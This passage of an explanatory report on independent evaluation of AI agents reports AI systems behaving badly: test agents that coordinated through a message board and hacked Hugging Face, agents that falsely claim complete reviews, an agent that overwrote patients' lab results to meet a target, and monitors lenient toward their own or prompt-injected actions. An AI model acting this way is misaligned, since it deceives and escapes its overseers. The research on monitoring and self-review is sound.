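OpenAI also had software that reads models' written reasoning and flags signs of trouble. It used this software on many training runs but not on these tests, which suggests it considered the tests less risky than they were. The company says the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI made it after the event and had improved its monitoring methods with the incident in mind.

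The decision to resume testing on July 7 looks more like the result of missing information. By OpenAI's account, the people leading the response did not know about the message board or understand how significant the agents' communication was. They thought the problem was a compromised service, which they had repaired. Given that understanding, restarting the tests was much more reasonable than it seems to someone who has read the whole table.

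These two explanations are hard to separate, though, because people pass on what they think is important. An employee who regards messages between agents as a curiosity won't wake an executive to report them. The executive then lacks information because the employee misjudged its importance. The same could happen at the shop if a customer-service worker noticed the agent paying two people for one order, assumed it was a glitch and fixed it by hand. The manager who later expanded the agent's powers could sincerely say that she had seen no sign of trouble.

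Hindsight makes all of these decisions look worse. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how a historical episode had ended rated that ending as more likely than people who did not know it did. A list of warning signs has the same effect because it leaves out the false alarms. If OpenAI's hacking tests set off 200 alerts a year and only two signalled something serious, staff who ignored every alert would be right 99% of the time. Even so, stopping a test for each alert would be worthwhile if a stop caused less than a hundredth of the loss caused by a serious incident.

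One of the outside investigators later published an essay on Planned Obsolescence titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The surprise of someone who investigates AI risks for a living suggests that OpenAI's staff were not foolish to miss the attack coming, although they had seen warning signs in May and June that outsiders had not.

They also had a more general warning from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which came out before the attack. OpenAI was one of four companies that took part. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It thought the agents could not yet make these very robust but expected that to change substantially within months. OpenAI could therefore have foreseen the possibility, though perhaps not the particular attack.

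OpenAI wrote in its public summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in its technical report it wrote that they "could have". *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* points out this difference, which matters because only "should have" is an admission that somebody made a mistake.

No independent investigator has published an account of who knew what at OpenAI. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days there and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They studied the agents' behaviour, mostly from July 7 onwards. Their remit did not cover the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's investigation process, so the account of who knew what comes from OpenAI, which is reviewing its own safety assessment.

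On the available evidence, staff misjudged what they saw in June, and leaders lacked important information in July. Neither finding shows that people overrated the models or the test environment *because* they had built them. A contractor on call that night who had no attachment to either might have given the same advice.

### When companies act on bad news

OpenAI's response to the attack shows that developers do not always explain away bad results. In the weeks that followed, it paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on its latest models intended for release, rather than just repairing the test environment and carrying on. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold while staff gathered more evidence about how the models behave, and the company said the work had caused significant costs and delays. Axios' *OpenAI saw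 warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI also delayed the release of its next model, Astra, while it re-evaluated its safety practices.

These decisions are good evidence that a developer can make a real sacrifice once it recognises a serious fault, but weaker evidence of how developers normally behave, because the attack was already public and OpenAI was under unusual pressure. According to Axios, the Alabama attorney general's office had subpoenaed the company over the attack, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. Carrying on as before would have been riskier for OpenAI that August than a year earlier.

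Companies also publish findings that embarrass them. Anthropic disclosed the eleven-month gap in its safeguards, and one of its employees proposed the project in which Rein attacked the company's monitors. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. This record is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers simply hide bad news.

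The public record probably still makes the companies look somewhat better than the full facts would. A company can disclose only the faults it has found, and may find an incident easier to admit just after a competitor has admitted a worse one. METR acknowledges that it left some unflattering claims out of its report on the four companies when the claims were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions. It also acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies influenced its judgment.

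## When AI systems judge their own work

Developers increasingly leave the checking of AI systems to AI. Coding agents write code and then review it, and assistants that use tools judge whether their own next action is safe. The refund team could have one model draft its agent's instructions, invent the 300 test conversations and grade the results. This would be close to a self-review, since the model could make the same errors in grading that it made in writing the instructions. The team might still regard it as an outside check because no engineer graded her own work.

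### One action, two framings

The 2025 workshop paper *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* tested whether a model judges an action differently when the action appears to be its own. It covers ten models and 4,500 samples, including ethical dilemmas, factual questions and situations on a computer. In 65 of the computer situations, the action was dangerous, such as clicking a link in a phishing email. Models rated the risk of the action by itself, and again in a conversation that showed them having just taken it. The average risk rating fell from 82 to 61 out of 100.

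The email, the link and the available information were the same in both versions, so a difference between the clicks cannot explain why the models rated their own as safer. The researchers had also written the click into the conversation themselves, so no model had chosen it. The effect was less consistent for factual questions, where models raised the score of their own written answers in 34% of cases, lowered it in 16% and left it unchanged in the rest.

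*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), a longer version of the study, found that the bias depends on where the action appears in the conversation. When insecure code appeared in a message from the user, telling the model that it had written the code typically changed its risk rating by less than half a point out of ten. But when the code appeared in the model's own part of the conversation, the model rated it as much less risky. The bias was strongest when the model had actually just written the code.

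Developers can overestimate a safety tool that judges its own work. Khullar and colleagues had models fix software bugs and rate whether their fixes were correct, then scored the ratings with the measure used for Epic's sepsis model, where 0.5 is random and 1 is perfect. Ratings given in a fresh conversation scored 0.99, but ratings given in the same reply as the fix scored 0.89, mostly because the models overrated faulty fixes. The score stayed at 0.99 when the researchers put another model's fixes into the same format. A developer who tests a monitor on stored examples would therefore expect 0.99 but get 0.89 once the monitor judges its own work.

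In another setting, the bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve code that followed a prompt injection, which is a malicious instruction hidden in text that a model reads. Copying the action into a new conversation and asking for the rating there reliably reduced the bias and takes little effort, whereas giving the model more room to reason did not reliably help. The tasks were short and simple, though, so it is unclear how large the bias is in an agent that has been working for hours.

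A fresh conversation also doesn't make a model a good reviewer of its own work. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). On a measure that rewards finding errors and penalises false alarms, the model scored 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the session that had produced the work, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

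### Confident agents and unread files

Agents also overestimate how often they succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent, running on the same model, then inspected each result and estimated the probability that it worked. In a further round, the researchers told the second agent to look for bugs before estimating.

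| Model | Actual success | Predicted after an ordinary review | Predicted after a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% |

Searching for bugs brought the estimates closer to the truth but left them far too high. In one case, a model added a missing field to a book database, but the change failed. The ordinary reviewer had found the change sensible and given it an 85% chance of working. The reviewer that looked for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave the field out, and gave the change a 25% chance.

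For GPT, however, the instruction lowered the estimates by about the same amount whether or not the code worked. A developer could have done better by leaving the instruction out and correcting the ordinary estimates statistically. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell further for code that failed, which suggests better judgment, but 100 tasks were too few to rule out chance. All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures when they saw only the task and the existing code than after an ordinary review of the finished solution. That difference could also be due to chance, but it fits the idea that plausible-looking work reassures a reviewer.

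Self-attribution bias can't explain these results, because the reviewing agent was shown the code as somebody else's. Favouritism doesn't explain them either. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT gave its own code an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini also rated GPT's code higher, at 91% against 72% for its own. The ratings may partly reflect better code, since GPT solved more of the tasks in the main experiment. Each model was overconfident about the other's code as well as its own, so swapping reviewers would not have solved the problem.

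These models are no longer the strongest, and a model that succeeds more often has less room to be overconfident. But newer agents have a related fault. They overstate how much they have checked. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and recorded which files each agent looked at. They counted a file as looked at if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. All the files for a task would have fit in the model's working memory at once, yet agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

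In about half of the runs where the agent didn't look at every file, it falsely claimed a complete review in its report, and in about another quarter it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file.

Suppose the refund team asks an agent to read all 300 test conversations, and it reads 200 and reports that all 300 were clean. By the rule of three, the team would put the upper bound on the rate of harmful actions at 1%, but 200 clean conversations support a bound of 1.5%. The false report is easier to catch than a biased judgment because the team can compare it with a log of the files the agent opened.

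Smyth and colleagues used a program to measure the reading, but they used Claude Opus 4.8 to classify what the reports claimed. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest share of misleading reports among its incomplete runs, at 59%. That result may well be accurate, but it would be more convincing if a model from another company had judged the reports.

### Self-preference and general leniency

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to check whether judges favour their own models. It puts agents under pressure to reach a target they can't reach honestly. In one scenario, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. One model declared the other 25 patients' laboratory results to be data-entry errors and overwrote them.

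In the latest version of the benchmark, four of the twelve models tested also served as judges. For each judge's own runs, Li and colleagues compared the share that the judge scored as misconduct with the share that counted as misconduct by the median score of the other three judges. A judge might find less misconduct than the others because it scores its own runs leniently, or because it scores all runs leniently. To separate these explanations, the researchers made the same comparison for runs by other models and subtracted the result. The figures are in percentage points, and a negative number in the first two columns means the judge was more lenient than the others.

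| Judge | On its own runs | On other models' runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | −3.8 | +3.6 | −7.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | −2.5 | +4.0 | −6.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.0 | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0 | −1.5 | +1.5 |

Grok and GPT were stricter than the other judges on other models' runs and more lenient on their own, which looks like self-preference. Gemini was the most lenient with itself, partly because it was lenient in general. Claude showed no leniency towards itself, but the other judges had found no misconduct in any of its 80 runs, so there was none for it to excuse.

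All of this is weak evidence, because the gaps in the first column come from only two to four runs per model. Li and colleagues did not test whether chance could explain the differences, and no human checked the judges' scores.

When the same models judged their own misconduct afterwards, they usually recognised it. Grok did so in 46 of 49 runs, Gemini in 31 of 35 and GPT in 14 of 17. The judges saw each run in a separate request that attributed it to "an AI agent", which is close to the fresh conversation that Khullar and colleagues recommend. This may be why the leniency was small. The results also suggest that a separate check before the refund agent pays could stop some payments that the agent would make under pressure.

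### How far the likeness to people goes

The results for models resemble some of the results for people. Trouche and colleagues found that people judged their own arguments more critically when the arguments seemed to come from somebody else. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites a finding that 14 openly available models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors when checking their work, but caught the same errors when these seemed to come from outside.

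Models' bias towards their own work also differs from people's. In Gregg and colleagues' experiments, people favoured a theory after simply being told it was theirs, whereas telling a model it had written some code made little difference. A model's self-attribution bias also largely goes away in a new conversation, while an engineer stays attached to her agent from day to day.

Several causes other than pride or effort could explain these results. A model produces text that fits the conversation so far, and once it has clicked the link, a low risk rating fits better than a high one. Khullar and colleagues suspect that this is a side effect of training models to behave like consistent agents. They also describe earlier research that traced models' preference for their own writing to familiarity. Models give higher scores to text that is predictable to them, and this includes their own. To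 explain overclaiming, Smyth and colleagues point to research suggesting that reinforcement learning makes models sensitive to what they predict graders will reward, which sometimes makes them less honest.

Nobody has yet established which of these causes matters most. Until somebody does, we can learn little from the bias in models about why engineers overrate their agents, and remedies that work for models may not work for engineers. For example, a model can easily judge its work in a new conversation, without the context of having produced it, but an engineer can't forget that she built the agent.

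### A second opinion from another model

Using a different model as the reviewer should help if different models make different mistakes. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, tested whether they do by repeating Knight and Leveson's missile experiment with coding agents instead of students. Forty-eight programs, written with models from several companies, passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 never failed in a million more. But on 429 tests, at least two programs failed together, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many made the same geometry mistake, drawing the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

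Letting three programs vote still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that had failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for individual programs would have been about 173. None of the programs written with OpenAI's Codex failed, so using only that agent would have worked better than voting, if anyone had known in advance to choose it.

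*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion in a broader test of twelve models on 224 programming problems. Combining five solutions by majority vote raised the share of correct programs from 88% to 91%, less than half the improvement possible if the solutions had failed independently. When all the solutions came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible improvement. Using different models therefore helps, but much less than the number of models suggests.

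Models that act as judges share errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and it was 0.60 on a set of questions about safety. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much evidence as

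*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent judges. For three judges and a correlation of 0.56, that is 3/2.12, or about 1.4.

Some of these shared errors may come from mistakes in the answer key, which count against every judge that answers correctly. But studies of other tasks also find strongly correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

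It is less clear whether choosing a model from another company helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more similar between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between judges from the same company (0.40) as between judges from different ones (0.42). The correlation between these leading models and smaller ones that anyone can download was only 0.07. Adding five of the smaller models to a panel of six leading ones raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5% on the general questions and from 67.3% to 71.3% on the safety questions. On the general questions, though, a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok did better, at 93.3%.

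In Song's experiment, two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer rather than a different one. A weaker model reviewed no better than the original model. The study was small, and Song could not confirm that all the records of the same-model reviews were unedited.

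The refund team should therefore choose a reviewing model that is different from the one that did the work and at least as capable. It should show that model the work in a fresh conversation and tell it to look for faults. The team should not multiply the two models' error rates, because the models' errors, like those of human designers and testers, are not independent. If each model missed 20% of harmful payments and their errors were independent, 4% of harmful payments would get past both models. With a correlation of 0.56, about 13% would.

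The team can measure how often both judges miss the same case by having people label a set of its own transcripts. If the set includes 50 harmful payments, independent judges would both miss about two of them, while judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.56 would both miss six or seven. Hossain and colleagues also recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes before relying on a vote.

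Agreement between models is otherwise a poor guide. Kaddour and colleagues had three models predict, before any work began, whether the agent would succeed at each task. The models agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. If the team and the models both overlook a problem, such as the stolen gift cards, labelled examples won't reveal it, but customer complaints and the bank's records of disputed payments could.

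## What makes an evaluator independent

An evaluator can be independent in one respect and dependent in others. The refund team could have its agent checked by another company's model, which had no part in building the agent, but the team would still choose the transcripts, write the instructions and decide who sees the results. A human consultant would be in much the same position if she read only the transcripts the team sent her and needed its approval to publish.

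### Technical, managerial and financial independence

The engineering association IEEE's standard for checking software, IEEE 1012, divides independence into three parts (IEEE, 2005). The latest edition also covers hardware and whole systems (IEEE, 2025).

*Technical independence* means the evaluators took no part in developing the software. They form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tests and tools. If they have to share a tool with the developers, they first check that its faults can't hide faults in the software.

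*Managerial independence* means that the evaluators belong to a separate organisation and decide for themselves what to examine, how and when. They send their findings to the developers and to the project's managers at the same time, without needing the developers' approval.

*Financial independence* means someone outside the development organisation controls the evaluators' budget, so the developers can't cut it or spend it on finishing the product.

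Each part should counter different biases:

| Part | For the refund agent | Biases it should counter |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The evaluator did not build the agent and writes her own tests | Attachment to one's own work, blindness to one's own errors, shared blind spots |
| Managerial | She chooses what to test and reports directly to the shop's board | Choosing tests the agent will pass, rechecking only bad results, leaving doubts out of the report |
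| Financial | The board sets her budget | Leniency towards whoever controls the money |

Some problems remain even if an evaluator has all three. If she sees no failures in 300 conversations and declares the agent safe, she is too certain, just as the team would be. She may prefer tests that the agent should pass, as the students in Salman and colleagues' study did with a program they had not written. She may also share the team's blind spots, as the programmers in Knight and Leveson's study shared one another's.

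Financial independence, as IEEE defines it, protects only the budget for the current evaluation. An evaluator with a guaranteed budget may still hope that the developer will hire her again. She can report bad results without losing anything only if the developer has no say in whether she gets more work.

IEEE grades five common arrangements on the three parts of independence. The most independent arrangement usually involves a separate company, and regulations generally require this arrangement where a failure could kill people. In another arrangement, the main contractor on a large project hires the evaluators. They have their own staff and a protected budget, but their managerial independence is limited because they report to a company that helped build the system.

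Evaluators within the developer's organisation have limited independence in all three respects. They may share the assumptions that led their colleagues to miss an error, and may test less aggressively to avoid conflict. The developer can also take away their funding when a project runs late. The US National Academies warn that critical deadlines and tight budgets can lead managers to reduce independent checking when they should increase it. In-house evaluators do have the advantage of already knowing the system.

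### How other fields match independence to the stakes

Full independence is expensive, so several industries require more independence where a failure would do more harm. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant in an emergency. It has four safety integrity levels, and the more demanding ones require a more independent assessor. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* reproduces the standard's minimum requirements. The failure rates below are for systems that act only when something goes wrong.

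| Safety integrity level | Permitted failures when the system has to act | Least independent assessor allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 1 in 10 | A separate person |
| 2 | Fewer than 1 in 100 | A separate person or department |
| 3 | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | A separate department or organisation |
| 4 | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | A separate organisation |

At levels 2 and 3, the more distant assessor is more appropriate if the developers have little experience with similar designs, the design is complex, or the technology is new. A company building its first AI agent would meet all three conditions.

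According to the automation firm Omron, a company's own assessors can count as a separate organisation if they have separate management and resources, while some companies may have to hire an outsider even to provide a "separate person". The rules also vary between closely related standards. The engineering company ABB notes that IEC 61511, the version for process plants, is less strict and does not tie the assessor's independence to the consequences of failure.

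Aviation mainly achieves independence by separating people rather than organisations. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sets five levels according to the worst effect a fault could have on the aircraft (Holloway and Graydon, 2018, *Explicate '78*). Level A is the most critical, and level E has no requirements. The standard requires independence for 30 of the 71 objectives at level A and 18 of the 69 at level B.

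In practice, according to LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, the person who checks a piece of work at these two levels must not be the person who produced it. Someone other than the programmer has to write the tests of the code's detailed requirements, although the programmer may write tests of the broader ones. This is meant to stop one misreading from affecting both the code and its tests, as happened when the refund engineer tested the wrong 30-day period. The checker can work for the same company and even report to the same manager. LDRA, which sells verification tools, says a suitable tool can also replace the second person.

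Accountants have stricter rules about colleagues. Their international ethics code describes a *self-review threat*, the risk that an accountant will not properly evaluate her own or a colleague's earlier work when she relies on it for a new judgment. If a firm audits a listed company, it may not provide that company with any other service that might create this threat. For smaller clients, the firm may provide some such services if it takes precautions, such as using different staff. Under the rule for listed companies, a consultancy that had helped write the refund agent's safeguards could not evaluate them, even if it sent someone who had never seen them.

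The two approaches address different biases. A colleague can notice that an engineer has misread the refund policy. But she has much the same interest as the engineer in the company's success, so she gives the public less protection against an overly favourable judgment.

### Effective challenge in banks

IEEE's three parts protect an evaluator's judgment, but they don't ensure that she is competent or that anyone will act on her findings. US bank regulators addressed both gaps in the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, which covered the models banks use for tasks such as estimating whether borrowers will repay. The regulators wanted "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed.

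Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Validators were generally not supposed to be the model's developers or users, or to have a stake in whether it passed. They needed technical knowledge, familiarity with the business and enough authority to get problems fixed. If they found significant deficiencies, the bank was supposed to stop using the model or restrict it tightly until the deficiencies were resolved. The regulators suggested judging validators' influence by whether their work had led to changes in models.

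The guidance also warned banks not to rely on a model's users to find its faults, because users are less likely to question a result that benefits them. A refund manager whose costs have fallen since the agent was deployed may complain when it is slow but not when it wrongly refuses a customer's claim.

The regulators wrote that independence is "not an end in itself" and that banks should judge it by actions and outcomes. They accepted that developers and users could be the best people to do some of the validation, provided an independent party critically reviewed their work and did additional validation itself. They said developers should be an important source of information but not the only one.

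In April 2026 regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It still calls for effective challenge by reviewers with expertise, independence and influence, but puts more weight on the rigour of the review than on the reviewers' place in the organisation. It is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for departing from it. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly, so it would not cover a bank's own refund agent. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) notes that the agencies plan to ask for information about such systems.

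There is a good case for caring more about an evaluator's rigour than about its reporting lines, since a separate department can become a formality. A paper from GARP (2022), an association of risk managers, reports from work with banks that they often blurred the boundary between model validators and the business, and that validators had come to run set tests and produce results that suited the bank. This evidence is practitioners' experience, not measurement. But rigour is harder for an outsider to verify than reporting lines, so a bank that wants a lenient review may find it easier to get one if rigour is the main test.

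### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Most of these rules rest on experience and reasoning. The best direct test of financial independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential have to submit a yearly audit. The factories chose and paid their own auditors. On paper, the audit rules were strict. An audit firm could work for a factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports. Yet regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Factories typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the cost of taking the required measurements.

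For Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, the regulator let the researchers change these rules for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, for two years. At those plants:

- the researchers assigned auditors at random;
- a central fund paid them a fixed fee, initially 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of a proper audit;
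- engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings;
- in the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' readings earned more.

The remaining plants kept the old system. Near the end of the study, engineers also repeated readings at a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual emissions.

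Auditors under the old system reported that particle emissions from boiler chimneys were over the legal limit at only 7% of plants, while the engineers found 59% over it. Auditors put 73% of plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but only 19% of the engineers' readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at plants under the new rules, so the improvement can't be due only to better firms joining the experiment. The firms behaved differently depending on who had chosen and paid them, and on whether anyone was checking.

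Pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. A few very dirty plants under the old system had a large influence on the result, and the reduction was between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings. Plants had reason to respond because the regulator could punish them, for example by cutting off their electricity. An honest report about an AI agent would probably achieve less if nobody could delay the agent's launch.

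The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depended on one another. A fixed fee from a central fund does little if plants can still choose a lenient auditor, and occasional checks do little if a reputation for leniency still brings in work.

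Checks on an evaluator don't have to be frequent if the penalty for leniency is large enough. Suppose an evaluator could gain 20,000 euros in future work by being lenient about the refund agent, and somebody checks 20% of her evaluations by repeating them. If a check always exposes leniency, she has no financial reason to be lenient once exposure would cost her more than 20,000/0.2, or 100,000 euros.

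The experiment should be applied to AI with caution, for two reasons. The auditors were apparently inventing readings deliberately, whereas a developer who believes in her system is honestly biased. And nobody can measure how often an agent will do something rare as directly as an engineer can remeasure a chimney's emissions ten days later. But a second evaluator can rescore the same transcripts, and changes that make lying less profitable should also weaken the wish to believe good news. 3ie, which funds and promotes evaluations of development programmes, reports that the findings led to improvements in Gujarat's audit system.

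### Independent in name

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely bond issuers are to repay their debts. The agencies are separate companies with their own analysts and methods, but since the 1970s the issuers have usually paid for the ratings. An issuer that expects a poor rating from one agency can hire another. The arrangement became notorious after the 2008 financial crisis. According to the official US inquiry, the agency Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

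That figure doesn't prove that payment biased the ratings. Even an honest agency would have been wrong if it hadn't foreseen the collapse in house prices, and many investors with their own money at stake didn't foresee it. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that give better evidence. One found that an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt more accurately than the team that handled the rating business, and that the difference between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The other compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business to lose.

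Charging investors for ratings would not remove every conflict, because investors who already own a bond also don't want it downgraded. Gujarat avoided both problems by paying auditors from a central fund and letting neither side choose them.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when evaluators work for the developer. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, has long let selected employees of aircraft makers do much of its certification work because it lacks the staff and some of the specialist knowledge to do it alone. At Boeing, these employees represented the FAA but stayed on Boeing's payroll. Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS, part of the flight-control software, to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

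A congressional investigation published in 2020 found that Boeing had assumed pilots would react to such a fault within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react and judged the outcome catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, and the investigators found no sign that any of them had told the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who responded reported potential undue pressure.

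Dependence on Boeing was one cause, and incomplete information was another. Boeing made MCAS more powerful late in development, and the FAA did not fully understand the change. A fully independent evaluator could have made the same mistake if given the same information. In January 2020, an official committee concluded that delegating certification work was generally sound. Later that year, Congress kept the delegation system but required the FAA to approve the people who represent the agency, and prohibited companies from interfering with their work.

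DO-178C's separation of programmers and testers could not have prevented the crashes either, because the software did what its specification required. Holloway and Graydon observe that the standard depends fundamentally on the system requirements and on a separate safety process. For the same reason, an independent tester who checks the refund agent only against the team's instructions would miss the stolen gift cards.

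### Disclosing a conflict of interest

Disclosure is an easier remedy than changing who pays. A consultancy can state at the top of its report that the developer hired it. But *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure can make advice more biased. Participants guessed the value of coins in a jar they had seen briefly from a distance, with help from advisers who had examined it more closely. Advisers who earned more when the guesses were accurate suggested $16.48 on average. Those who earned more when the guesses were high suggested $20.16 if the participants didn't know about this incentive, and $24.16 if they did.

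Participants who knew about the advisers' incentive relied less on the advice, but not by enough to offset its greater bias. Their guesses were less accurate than those of participants who didn't know. The advisers may have exaggerated because they expected participants to discount their advice. They may also have felt freer to exaggerate once everyone had been warned.

Disclosure can work better when advisers are still free to refuse the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, and those who would have to disclose it were more likely to avoid it. A consultancy that has to publish its fees might turn down a contract that would make it look partial. But once an evaluator has accepted the conflict, the reader has to guess how much it influenced her. The shop's board can't tell whether to add one or fifty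 harmful actions per 10,000 conversations to her estimate.

### What outsiders cost

Independent evaluators usually know less about a system than the people who built it. An outsider may spend most of a two-week evaluation learning how a refund agent connects to the payment system, which any engineer on the team could have explained in an hour. She can ask the engineer, but she will also hear the engineer's view of which parts are safe. She can limit the influence of that view by writing her own list of hazards before they talk.

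Outsiders also tend to arrive late. If an evaluator concludes two days before launch that the agent should never have had direct access to payments, the shop will be tempted to add a warning message and launch anyway. IEEE intended its evaluators to work alongside the developers from the start. It describes an arrangement in which a separate organisation works with the developers and comments on drafts. The developers get findings sooner, but the evaluators lose some technical independence as they absorb the developers' way of thinking.

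Evaluators have biases too. Someone whose reputation depends on finding faults may present a trivial one as serious. If people will blame an evaluator for missing a theft but never for causing a needless delay, she has a reason to be too cautious. An evaluator who approved last year's version may also be reluctant to find a fault in the new one that she should have noticed then, and after enough rounds she is in effect reviewing her own work.

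Rotation helps with this last problem. The accountants' code generally limits a lead partner on a listed company's audit to seven years. But each new evaluator has to learn the system. Gujarat's three-year limit also did little good while plants could still choose a lenient replacement.

### Why developers still have to test

An independent evaluation can also weaken the developers' own checks. Suppose that developers normally catch 80% of an agent's faults and an outside evaluator then catches half of the rest, so that 10% reach customers. If the developers relax because somebody else will check, and catch only 60%, then 20% reach customers, as many as if the developers had worked normally without an evaluator. These figures are invented, but the risk is plausible, since the web developers whom Prechelt and colleagues observed felt more responsible for quality when they had no separate testers.

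Replacing the developers' tests with an outsider's would also waste what the developers know. In the earlier example with 100 possible hazards, fewer got past the outsider and the team together than past the outsider alone. The team can also test every day, while an outsider may come once a year. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, considers both self-assessments and independent evaluations of AI important, and notes that self-assessments will often be the starting point.

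The refund shop could combine the two at modest cost by using the approach from Gujarat. The team would run and score its 300 conversations as before, and the board would choose an evaluator to rescore a random sample of 60. If the team had wrongly scored five harmful conversations as clean, the sample would have about a 68% chance of including at least one. If the team had misjudged only one, the chance would be 20%, so a clean recheck would be weak evidence against rare mistakes.

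Rescoring can't reveal a hazard that appears in none of the 300 conversations, so the evaluator also needs time and money to write her own tests. The team should not see these tests before she runs them. She is more likely to think of stolen gift cards if she has investigated retail fraud than if she has spent her career testing language models.

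## Independence rules for AI evaluation and their gaps

The refund shop's board can decide whether to hire an outside evaluator, but governments have begun to set rules for companies that train the most powerful models. As of December 2026, the main ones are a European code of practice, laws in California, New York and Illinois, and an accord between the White House and six companies. Of these, only the Illinois law makes regular outside audits a legal requirement, starting in 2028.

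### Who chooses, who pays and who publishes

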